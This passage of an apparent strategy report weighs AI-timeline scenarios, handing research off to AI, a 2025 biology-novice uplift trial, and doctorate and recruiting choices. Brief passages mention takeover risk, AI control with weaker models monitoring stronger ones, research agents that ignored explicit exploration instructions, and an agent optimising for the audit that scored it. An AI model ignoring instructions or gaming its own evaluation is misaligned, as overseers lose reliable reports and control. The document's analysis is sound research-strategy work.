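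Funders, by contrast, would struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, whereas by 2035 organisations could have grown large enough to spend the money. Later funders may also be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI workers, provided that humans can control them and that AI doesn't surpass that level within months.

The logarithmic model from the LessWrong answer helps explain this difference, because it makes the value of a small contribution proportional to its share of the total. Taylor and MacAskill cite past growth of 10–25% a year in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. At that rate, the field would be 2.1 to 6 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027, so a year of labour would be that many times larger as a share of the total in 2027, well above both thresholds. Money, unlike a year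 of labour, can be saved for later. If a fund grows as fast as the field, it keeps its share, and the better future in the 2035 scenario favours waiting to spend it.

The upper growth rate may be too optimistic. It comes from committed funds rising from $10 billion to $29.5 billion between 2015 and 2021, excluding money from the collapsed crypto exchange FTX. The newsletter version gives this as 24% a year, but over six years it is closer to 20%. At that rate the field would still be more than four times as large after eight years, so the argument for direct workers still holds.

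The advice for direct workers has become outdated faster. When the note came out, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, and the authors thought work against takeover had the most leverage if AI arrived in two to ten years. By December 2026, the 2027 scenario left only a year. Someone already working at an AI company might still get a lot done in that time, but most others would probably find it easier to meet the threshold for 2028 or 2029.

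Taylor and MacAskill tentatively conclude that people who want to improve the long-run future should focus on AI arriving around 2045. Such work only matters if AI doesn't take over, and they think takeover is less likely if AI arrives late, because institutions would have more warning and slower progress would give developers more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% for AI arriving in 2027 and 85% for AI arriving in 2045 (invented figures), the same improvement would be worth about 1.4 times as much in the later case. However, today's models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, and AI that arrives soon is more likely to be of this kind.

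This recommendation is weaker than the one for direct workers, because the authors don't know whether later work could improve the future by as much. People would understand the problem better and have more resources, but would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI. If their work achieved a third less as a result, that would slightly outweigh the 1.4-fold gain.

In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt said he had the most sympathy for this counterargument. If much of the work should go into better futures, and that work has more leverage when AI arrives late, his advice to focus on early dates applies to fewer people. He doubted both premises but was very uncertain.

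In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord agrees that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the time when society is least prepared. But he wants people to specialise rather than all follow the average answer, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible date. He thinks someone who can achieve something now should keep at it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give that up. Delaney likewise thinks people at AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all have the same timelines.

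### What the answer assumes about China and the speed of progress

Taylor and MacAskill don't put much trust in their own numbers. They first thought the future would probably be better if AI arrived later, because early arrival seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they realized they hadn't fully considered how much more likely China is to lead at later dates. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They consider their main contribution to be the idea that the comparison should include the value of the future.

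Taylor gave enough detail about extreme concentration of power to show how much depends on China. Her inputs were:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US gains a decisive lead | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of a coup if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Chance that China gains a decisive lead | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of extreme concentration if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Total risk | 24% | 21% | 27% |

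These totals are close to the 24%, 20% and 25% that she used. In the 2027 scenario, most of the risk comes from a coup in the United States, but by 2045 almost all of it comes from China.

If China's chance of a decisive lead instead stayed at 10% and the United States had the rest, the risk would fall to about 13% in 2035 and 10% in 2045. The value of the 2035 future would rise from 0.27 to 0.30, and direct workers would need 43% more risk reduction, rather than 29%, to favour 2027. Growing Chinese influence therefore strengthens the case for early dates, at least compared with 2035.

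The 2045 future would still be worth only 0.19, less than the 2027 one, because Taylor's figures for values and reflection are also low for that date. Those figures partly reflect the same worry about China and a fear that persuasive AI will distort people's values. If they stayed at their 2035 levels too, 2045 would be about as good as 2035.

It is reasonable to expect China to have a better chance of leading later. It is building its own chip industry, and Taylor and MacAskill think later AI progress is more likely to depend on expanding chip production, which China may be good at. But the 50% chance of extreme concentration under a Chinese lead is a guess, and the argument depends heavily on it. Taylor and MacAskill also think a Chinese lead might help in one way, because tight state control of information could protect people from ideas that AI has made dangerously persuasive, though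 they are unsure how much weight to give this.

The comparison also assumes that the United States becomes safer from coups over time. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord is less sure what state the country will be in by the mid-2030s, or whether it will still be an ally of Europe. He thinks a European or international AI project would be pointless if AI were two years away but could be the most important thing to build if AI were ten years away. Taylor's and MacAskill's figures cover only American and Chinese leads, so they may undervalue later futures in which someone else has a serious chance of leading.

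The other big assumption is that a later arrival means slower progress afterwards. Taylor and MacAskill give two reasons. AI can improve through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and the faster routes are likely to be automated first. And if each improvement is hard to make, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly after that. Slower progress gives institutions time to react, which is partly why Taylor's estimate of the risk of a coup falls from 22% for 2027 to 10% for 2035.

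Progress could also be gradual even if AI arrives early. Ord suggests in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that even an AI with all human research skills might run into rising complexity or fundamental limits. If slower progress lowered the 2027 coup risk to 10%, Taylor's threshold would drop from about 30% to about 15%. But the takeover risk would probably fall too, and direct workers would then have less danger to remove, so the lower threshold wouldn't necessarily make 2027 a better target.

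Late arrival could also be sudden. Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence, but he recognises that it might let computing power build up and leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. If the coup risk in 2035 were 22%, Taylor's threshold would be about 19%. Funders would lose more than other people from a sudden late arrival, because they might have only a few months to hire controllable AI workers.

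The thresholds depend on the assumption that only near-best futures matter much. Someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive might value most futures without a takeover about equally. For that person, the threshold for favouring 2027 over 2035 nearly disappears, and the choice depends on which date is more likely and how much risk the work would remove.

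## Research that later AI systems could take over

If transformative AI is only a few years away, cheap AI research labour is probably even closer. Someone choosing a project today therefore has to consider whether an AI system could soon do the same work for a few dollars an hour. Some people who take this prospect seriously would start ambitious research now and count on a *handoff*, in which AI systems continue the unfinished work. Others favour *punting*, which means leaving a question for later, when AI systems or better-informed people will answer it more cheaply.

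### Starting work that AI could finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) defends research that would have no practical use for decades if only humans worked on it. His main example is agent foundations, which tries to work out mathematically what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. It overlaps with decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. The on-time formula gives such work almost no value on short timelines, because *S(d)* is close to zero.

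Nesov answers that the researchers don't have to finish. When AI systems begin to do alignment research, people can tell them to pursue a line of research that has already been described, even very incompletely, instead of relying as much on the AI's own judgement about what is worth pursuing. People can also direct AI better in areas they understand better, so Nesov wants as much partial progress as possible in the years or months that remain, especially on clearing up confused concepts. He thinks this applies less to interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and AI control (using a model safely even if it is misaligned), since both may be useful soon anyway. His argument doesn't depend on there being any chance of long timelines.

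Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, pointed out that people who expect AI systems to take over their research should have different priorities from people who expect humans to finish it. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a research direction, their AI agents probably won't pursue it, and the earlier work may be wasted. Jurkovic would therefore put a lot of effort into making the direction credible and agreeing on how it would help. He also expects a period when AI agents are very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and companies want human experts to supervise them. People with recognised credentials or good relations with the companies are more likely to get those jobs. He would delay projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy, though he admits that engineering results can also make a direction more credible.

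John Wentworth doubted that company leaders would matter much. Because no company has a secure lead, he expected that outsiders could buy access to nearly the best models and use them for whatever they like. On this view, researchers should learn to work well with AI rather than try to win over executives. Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies control the computing power, and that once AI can automate research, they will use more of it for their own projects than they sell. Thane Ruthenis thought companies might stop selling their best models to the public once the models became very useful for cyberattacks. If progress also sped up, being 90 days behind the leader could mean working with a far weaker model. Theorists need less computing power than experimenters, so Teixeira's point is less of a problem for agent foundations, but Ruthenis's applies to both kinds of researcher.

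Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. A half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but the time spent writing it could have gone into safety work on existing systems or into policy. If the theory is wrong, handing it over could also entrench bad ideas. He also suspected that some theorists like the argument because it justifies what they were already doing.

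The tenfold figure is a guess, but some reduction seems hard to avoid, so the claim in Nesov's title is too strong. His argument doesn't depend on that claim. Without a handoff, a theory that comes too late has almost no value, and a tenth of the value of a very important result can still exceed the full value of a minor one.

Knowing whether to trust the AI that takes over is a harder problem. One commenter objected that AI capable enough to help may be misaligned, and that a research agenda would then be useless unless people could tell good results from bad ones. Another concluded that the most important things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it will ultimately work.

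### Leaving later questions for later

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author (2026), in *Which questions can't we punt?*, expect the same cheap labour and mostly recommend waiting for it. Their subject is AI strategy, or research into how the arrival of advanced AI will unfold and what people should do about it. The field has more open questions than people to work on them, but the authors expect AI and growing human interest to greatly increase its capacity at some point. Extra work done today will then have been worth very little, unless it helped with an earlier decision or brought the AI help forward. They therefore recommend that strategists concentrate on decisions that can't wait.

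Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the end of this early period a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. They guess this will happen in about five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. At 100 times today's capacity, the field could repeat five years of its present work in about 18 days, if more labour can speed up the work.

They sort the questions that deserve attention now into five groups:

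- *Understanding the early period* covers how AI will probably develop, what it will transform first, and which human institutions will keep working.
- *Preparing for early challenges* covers dangers that may come before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), such as power-seeking AI, coups and engineered diseases. It also covers how to repair the checks and balances that AI will weaken.
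- *Looking ahead* means finding out what state the world should be in when the early period ends, and which earlier choices will be hard to reverse.
- *Exploring levers* means asking what people can change, for example by speeding up some uses of AI so that they arrive before others.
- *Clarifying foundations* means finding better concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is when it consists of many other systems.

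For questions about later stages, they assume that the work should wait unless there is a reason to do it now. They don't drop whole subjects, though, and in most areas they divide the questions:

| Area | Leave for later | Worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI | Rules for managing weaker AI |
| AI safety | Much of the work on aligning or governing superintelligence | Risks from earlier systems, and better concepts for alignment |
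| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only very advanced AI makes possible | Defences against nearer coups, and coalitions against later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies | Possibly concepts and a rough look at what might happen |
| Deals with AI | Exactly what goals would make a misaligned AI accept a deal | Whether AI that can make deals will arrive before people want to make them |
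| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to an AI's reports about itself | When AI might first deserve moral consideration, and which decisions would be hard to undo |

There are several exceptions. It is often worth checking whether a problem that seems late could come early. Work that makes AI useful for strategy sooner is also worth doing now. Even when a question can wait, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would often do a quick first analysis in case they are wrong about the timing. And some late questions may need so many consecutive steps that work has to begin early. They give the example of how beings of vastly different size and intelligence could live together in a healthy way, which might require new theory.

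They come close to Nesov's position in arguing for foundational work. They think AI may learn to do strategic research within existing concepts before it can invent good new ones, so clearer concepts would stay useful for longer. They differ from Nesov mainly on theory aimed directly at superintelligence. Nesov would develop it as far as possible, whereas they would leave much of it for later, though they accept that prioritising it could be reasonable on some views of the future.

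### How much value early work keeps

A simple formula shows where the two arguments differ. Let *p* be the chance that AI does a large amount of work on a question before anyone needs the answer. Let *h* be the share of its value that today's work keeps if that happens. The work then keeps the following share of the value it would have without any AI help:

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *h*

| Chance that AI does the work in time (*p*) | *h* = 1% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 50% |
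|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 11% | 19% | 55% |
| 99% | 2% | 11% | 51% |

An *h* of 1% fits the case for punting, since today's work would add little to a later effort 100 times as large. Charbel-Raphaël's discount roughly corresponds to 10%. Nesov gives no figure, but his case for the subjects he favours requires a higher one, because he expects early work to influence what later AI labour is used for. A small amount of early work can keep much of its value if it leads a larger effort to choose better goals.

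The other number, *p*, is also uncertain. A commenter on the punting essay argued that a *p* of 50% only halves the value, which often isn't enough to change the choice. He thought it was hard to be more than 90% sure for most questions, because AI might become good at engineering long before philosophy, outsiders might not have access to it, or people might need the answer early enough to persuade others. One of the essay's authors thought confidence above 90% was often reasonable. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that the capacity for thinking about space strategy would grow greatly before anyone reached the moon.

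Even a 90% chance that AI will help with a later question doesn't justify ignoring it. With logarithmic returns, as in the LessWrong model, the question should still get about a tenth as much work as an equally important one with no chance of AI help. That could be much more than a quick first analysis, especially if the question is unusually important.

### How well AI did research in 2026

By August 2026, AI was already good at one kind of alignment research, finding training methods that reduce bad behaviour in language models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes AI agents working on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each kind, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked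 in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closes half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Because the overall score was a geometric mean, failing to improve even one reduced it to zero. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on a benchmark they had hidden from the agents. For all ten behaviours, the top method did better than the untrained model, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

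They compared these results with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the behaviours. The best AI method beat the human ideas on all seven. Anthropic reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. The AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The methods may also have harmed the models, which got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general abilities could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Still, the work was cheap and fast, and people could use its results as a starting point.

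In a smaller test, the agents worked on a model more capable than themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This test is perhaps closer to what a handoff would require, although the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit used to score the model.

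In another experiment that bears on Nesov's argument, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Agents in both groups had read the same earlier research, so this doesn't establish that *h* is close to zero. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. A single run is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that AI benefits from a body of human research even when it doesn't need a person to choose the next experiment.

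Unlike agent foundations, these tasks also had a score that showed the agents within an hour or so whether an idea worked. The same is true of an earlier Anthropic project in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reported in April that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the problem matters because humans may one day have to align AI that is smarter than they are.

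Agents did much worse without a score to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper studied the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other studied how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model and more for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

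Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging computers and running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Neither agent used even half of its credit for the AI model.

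Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Their main agents ran on Opus 4.8, the model that beat the human ideas in the August study. The set-ups differed in other ways too, but the most likely explanation for the different results is that a clear score makes up for poor judgement about which ideas deserve more time.

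David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, lists five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a research task: how easily people can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback comes, how much training data exists, and how many fields the work combines. Strategic research does badly on most of these. It may therefore reach 100 times today's capacity much later than AI engineering, and people may have to make important decisions without much AI help in a world that AI has already changed a great deal. This lowers *p* for many strategy questions and weakens the case for leaving them to later AI systems.

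Company announcements are harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this contribution in the 81-page system card released with the smaller model. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research is more informative, but a company can speed up its research a lot by automating engineering while humans still choose what to investigate.

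### Deciding what to leave to AI

The two arguments suit different projects, and three questions help to decide between them.

If someone needs the answer before AI can supply it, the project can't wait. The deadline is when they have to make a decision, which may be well before transformative AI arrives. The on-time formula shows whether humans have a good enough chance of finishing by then.

Some work takes calendar time that more labour can't shorten. One reply to Nesov gave the example of research on ageing, much of which consists of collecting data about very slow processes. AI systems could quickly analyse thirty years of medical records, but they couldn't produce the records if nobody had kept them. Such work should start early even if AI will eventually do all the analysis.

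People have less reason to do the work themselves if they could check the AI's answer. Otherwise, they can use the time before the handoff to develop ways of checking it, or at least to understand the problem well enough to recognise a bad answer.

Under this test, reducing sycophancy in a small model can clearly be left to later AI systems, unless a company needs the fix at once. The work takes hours, established benchmarks measure the result, and AI can already do it. Most projects are less clear-cut, and it often makes sense to split them.

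Later AI systems could take over much of the theoretical work on how an AI should make decisions when other agents can predict its choices, perhaps because they are copies of it. People may need an answer once AI systems start negotiating with one another on important matters, which could easily happen after AI has become very good at mathematics, though nobody can be sure. The work requires no slow data collection. People could check the proofs with help from software, but no proof can show that the definition of a rational choice is the right one. So it makes sense to work now on the definitions, the conditions a solution has to meet and the reasons earlier attempts failed, and to leave most of the theorems for AI. The record of failed attempts might be particularly useful to agents like those in the NeurIPS experiment, which gave up on good ideas too early. But those agents also ignored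 explicit instructions about how long to explore, so they might not follow a written agenda either.

Suppose a team wants to follow 500 civil servants for three years to find out whether relying on AI advice makes them worse at noticing its mistakes. Governments need the answer before they hand AI a large part of their decisions. Extra labour can't shorten the three years, and a team that starts later can't measure how well people did before they used AI. On Ryan Greenblatt's estimates, with his probability spread evenly between his two dates, there is about a 70% chance that the study ends before AI research is fully automated. If the study is still running then, the data collected so far will still be useful. People can check an AI's analysis against the original records, so the team should spend its money on recruiting and testing participants as soon as possible and leave most of the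 analysis until AI can do it cheaply.

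## Academic papers, doctorates and training programmes

A project built around a three-year study, like the one of civil servants, takes much longer than three years. The team first has to find money, hire people and get ethical approval. Afterwards it has to write up the results, satisfy reviewers and reach somebody who can use the findings. The table illustrates plausible lengths for these stages in a project built around a one-year study, though a quick funder or a slow journal can change them by months.

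| Stage | Months | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Funding decision | 6 | 6 |
| Hiring and ethical approval | 6 | 12 |
| The study | 12 | 24 |
| Analysis and writing | 6 | 30 |
| Peer review and revision | 9 | 39 |
| Others read, cite and act on it | 9 | 48 |

On Ryan Greenblatt's estimates, again with the probability spread evenly between his two dates, a four-year project has a 60% chance of influencing anything before full automation of AI research. The chance rises to about 68% if the team posts a preprint (a version released before peer review) and readers act on it before the journal publishes, and to about 73% if the team also has funding from the start. Large machine-learning conferences are a compromise between preprints and journals, since they usually review papers in three or four months.

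### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Delay is a bigger problem when the thing being studied changes in the meantime. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that could be used for either medicine or weapons. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and ran 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They randomly assigned half the participants to use the internet without AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

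Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals and a list of available materials, but no instructions and nobody to ask. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest handicap to a large benefit.

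So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

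They posted the paper on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session and 237 days after the first. By then, all three companies had replaced the models that participants started with. The scores below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Company | Available from the first session | Score | Available at publication | Score |
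|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 |

Google released another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next day. Hong and colleagues had added new models during the trial as they came out, but participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The result therefore reflects a changing mix of models, mostly older than the newest ones on the list.

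Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score rises about nine points during a study that takes 237 days from first session to preprint, which is close to the 8.8-point gap between OpenAI's two models in the table.

Turnover at the top of the index looks even faster, but it exaggerates how quickly research goes out of date, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one. The nine-point gap is a fairer measure. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since it lost first place in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The laboratory sessions alone lasted longer than that, and the whole path to publication took almost five times as long.

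Nobody knows how much more a model that scores nine points higher would help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues ran the trial partly because benchmark scores might not translate into practical help, and in 2025 they mostly didn't. They warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer tools built for biology make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI. An official who read the paper in February could be fairly confident that the models of mid-2025 had not made novices several times as capable on average, but the paper was much weaker evidence about the models in use by then.

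### Work that outlasts a model

Some of Hong and colleagues' findings hardly depend on the models tested. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people without AI would complete the central tasks, almost twice the actual rate, while growing cells was easier than expected. Anyone planning another trial can use these figures to choose its size and tasks, and can also reuse the scoring method. By recording how far people got through each task, the researchers found that the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, an advantage that a simple count of successes largely hid.

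Even the figures for people without AI will slowly become outdated, because Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search engines, and fewer and fewer people will use the internet without AI. The explanation for the disappointing results may hold somewhat longer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because hand skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. This will stop limiting AI's usefulness once it can watch people work and show them what to do.

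A result tends to last longer the less it depends on one version of a model. A theorem about decision-making stays true when a company releases a new system, though it may turn out to address the wrong question. Records of how people worked before they had AI also keep their value. Benchmarks don't last as long as most datasets, because they stop distinguishing between models once most models get nearly everything right.

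Academics can also offer independence, which a company testing its own product cannot. The laboratory trial had an outside ethics board, and an independent statistician assigned participants to the groups. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Such arrangements take time, but they give officials a reason to believe results that the industry dislikes. An AI company can produce a technical report faster than a university, but outsiders may not trust the findings until a university has produced its own version.

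### Publishing faster and repeating the study

Preprints appear months sooner than journal articles, but without peer review. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a plan before they see the results, replaces part of that check. It lets readers of the laboratory trial see that completing the three central tasks was the planned measure and that the 1.4-fold estimate came from a later analysis, so they can give the estimate less weight without waiting for a journal.

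A registered plan also makes a study easier to repeat, because a second team could reuse the tasks, scoring and analysis code. If that team ran eight weeks of sessions and published four weeks later, the best models would gain only about three points on Epoch AI's index between the first session and the paper, instead of nine. The sessions would still be expensive, since participants in the original trial attended 37 on average, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours.

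Researchers could therefore save money by retesting each new model for specific failures and repeating the whole trial only once those failures disappear. In 2025, for example, models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Researchers can check within days whether a new model still makes those mistakes. If it doesn't, the old trial is a poor guide to what the new model can do, and another eight weeks in the laboratory may be worth the money.

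A conventional review may include nothing published during its last year or two of preparation. *Living reviews* shorten this delay because their authors update them whenever new studies appear. But a living review is only as current as the studies it covers, so it should give the model version and testing date for every result. Otherwise it can average an estimate from 2024 with one from 2026 and produce a figure that describes no system in use.

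### Starting a doctorate in 2027

People who completed a US research doctorate in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the programme, the same as in 2014, according to *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, a table from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. The 2024 median was 5.6 years for computer scientists, 6.0 for social scientists and 5.3 for mathematicians. These figures cover only people who finished, so a new student's chance of having a doctorate after six years is lower than they suggest.

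European doctorates are usually designed to take three or four years, although many students take longer. Most students already have a master's degree when they start, whereas the American figure often includes the master's stage. The European route is therefore much quicker for somebody who already has a master's and only slightly quicker for somebody who doesn't.

A student who starts a doctorate in October 2027 and takes 5.6 years will finish around May 2033. The hypothetical forecaster from earlier gives about a 59% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then. The doctorate would still have some value in that case, because students do research before they graduate. Whether it is better than taking a research job straight away depends on how useful that research is and how much more effective the person becomes afterwards.

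The table shows how many times as effective the graduate would have to be to make up for the years of study. It counts work until the end of 2036 and weights each year by the forecaster's probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived.

| Value of research during the doctorate, compared with a job | US, 5.6 years | Europe, 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Half as much | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
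| 80% as much | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

A degree that makes someone 50% more effective would be a very good one, so an American doctorate is hard to justify on these numbers unless the research itself is nearly as useful as a job. If work until 2050 counts, the middle American figure falls from 2.3 to 1.4, which many doctorates might achieve. People with shorter timelines than the forecaster's would need larger gains, as would anyone who accepts tlevin's rough threefold weighting for work done before 2029.

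On these numbers, the choice of supervisor and topic matters more than the choice between a doctorate and a job. A student who can begin useful work in the first year, post it as preprints and change topic when models change loses little compared with an employee, while one who faces two years of courses followed by a supervisor's old project loses a lot. The table also assumes that a research job is available at once, so a funded place may be better than the alternatives a person actually has.

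A doctoral student who leaves for a job in 2029 because little time seems to be left keeps the skills, contacts and any published papers, but not the credential. That matters if Nikola Jurkovic is right that companies will look for recognised experts to supervise their AI agents, because employers may give little credit for a degree that is three-quarters finished. Students in programmes that award a master's along the way at least have that degree from their first couple of years.

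For people who already have the skills, a doctorate started now is mainly a way to gain authority, so its value depends on whom they need to convince. A university post or an expert role in government may require the degree, but a small research group may care much more about two good papers.

### How long recruiting takes to pay off

Training is also a decision for the people who would do the teaching, because every month they spend on it is a month away from their own research. Forethought's growth range of 10–25% a year gives a simple way to compare the two. Suppose 100 people have *T* years before a deadline. If they all start direct work immediately, they do 100 × *T* years of it between them. If they all spend the first year recruiting and increase their number by a fraction *g*, they do 100 × (1 + *g*) × (*T* − 1) years of work instead. Recruiting wins if

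*T* > 1 + 1/*g*

The deadline has to be more than five years away at 25% growth, and more than 11 years away at 10%. If recruits need two years of training before they can contribute, the thresholds rise to seven and 13 years.

A longer recruiting drive can achieve much more, but it takes longer to catch up. At 25% annual growth, five years of recruiting turns 100 people into 305. After about two and a half years of direct work, they overtake the 100 people who started direct work at the outset. By the end of year ten, they have done 1,526 person-years of direct work, compared with 1,000 without recruiting. But if transformative AI arrives at the end of year six, they have done only about half as much as they would have without recruiting.

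The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because most members of the effective altruism movement were not recruiting while it grew at these rates. If a fifth of them produced all the growth, each recruiter brought in five times as many newcomers as the model assumes, and the thresholds fall to about two years at 25% growth and three years at 10%, excluding training time. But some newcomers would have joined anyway, and the higher growth rate came from money rather than people, so recruiting may add fewer people than these rates imply.

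It therefore makes more sense to ask how many people a recruiter must bring in and how soon they can start. If the forecaster spends 2027 on direct work, she can expect to do 0.95 years of it before transformative AI arrives, since there is a small chance that the AI arrives during the year. The next table compares that with the work of different recruits, assuming each is as productive as she is and would not have joined otherwise.

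| Person recruited in 2027 | Starts useful work | Expected years of work by end of 2036 | Recruits needed to match a year of direct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher who changes topic | January 2028 | 4.3 | 0.22 |
| Mid-career entrant who retrains for a year | January 2029 | 3.5 | 0.27 |
| Student who first completes a US doctorate | Mid-2034 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Recruiting one senior researcher justifies more than four years of a recruiter's work, while recruiting one doctoral student justifies less than one year. The student's figure roughly doubles if research from the third year of the doctorate counts half as much as a job. If research during the degree gets no credit but the calculation runs until 2050, the figure rises to 3.5 years. Almost all of that increase comes from futures in which AI arrives late. Forethought likewise considers outreach to school and university students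 much less valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045.

Senior researchers aren't always the best people to recruit, because their laboratories, grants and reputations are tied to their current subjects. A recruiter might approach 50 without persuading any, but a senior researcher who does switch can bring students and give the subject credibility with a whole department. Mid-career people can be quick to train if the field needs what they already know. A security engineer who learns to protect AI models has much less to learn than one who wants to invent a new alignment method.

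Not all students need doctorates. A research fellowship gives newcomers a mentor and a project for a few months, and some produce useful work straight away. The August paper on automated alignment research, for example, came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. That example was chosen because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence about the typical fellow. The share of former fellows who now work in the field is also a poor measure of a programme's effect, because selective programmes choose people who were likely to find such jobs anyway.

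In an invented example, a fellowship uses four years of staff and mentor time to train 30 people. Sixty per cent then join the field, but only a quarter of those would have stayed out of it without the programme. The programme has therefore added 4.5 people, or about 1.1 for each year of staff and mentor time. That is about four times the 0.27 needed for the programme to be worthwhile if those people start work in January 2029, even though most of those who joined would have done so anyway. The programme would not be worthwhile if the mentors' own research were more than about four times as valuable as the work of the people they add, which is possible when a few experienced researchers do most of the mentoring.

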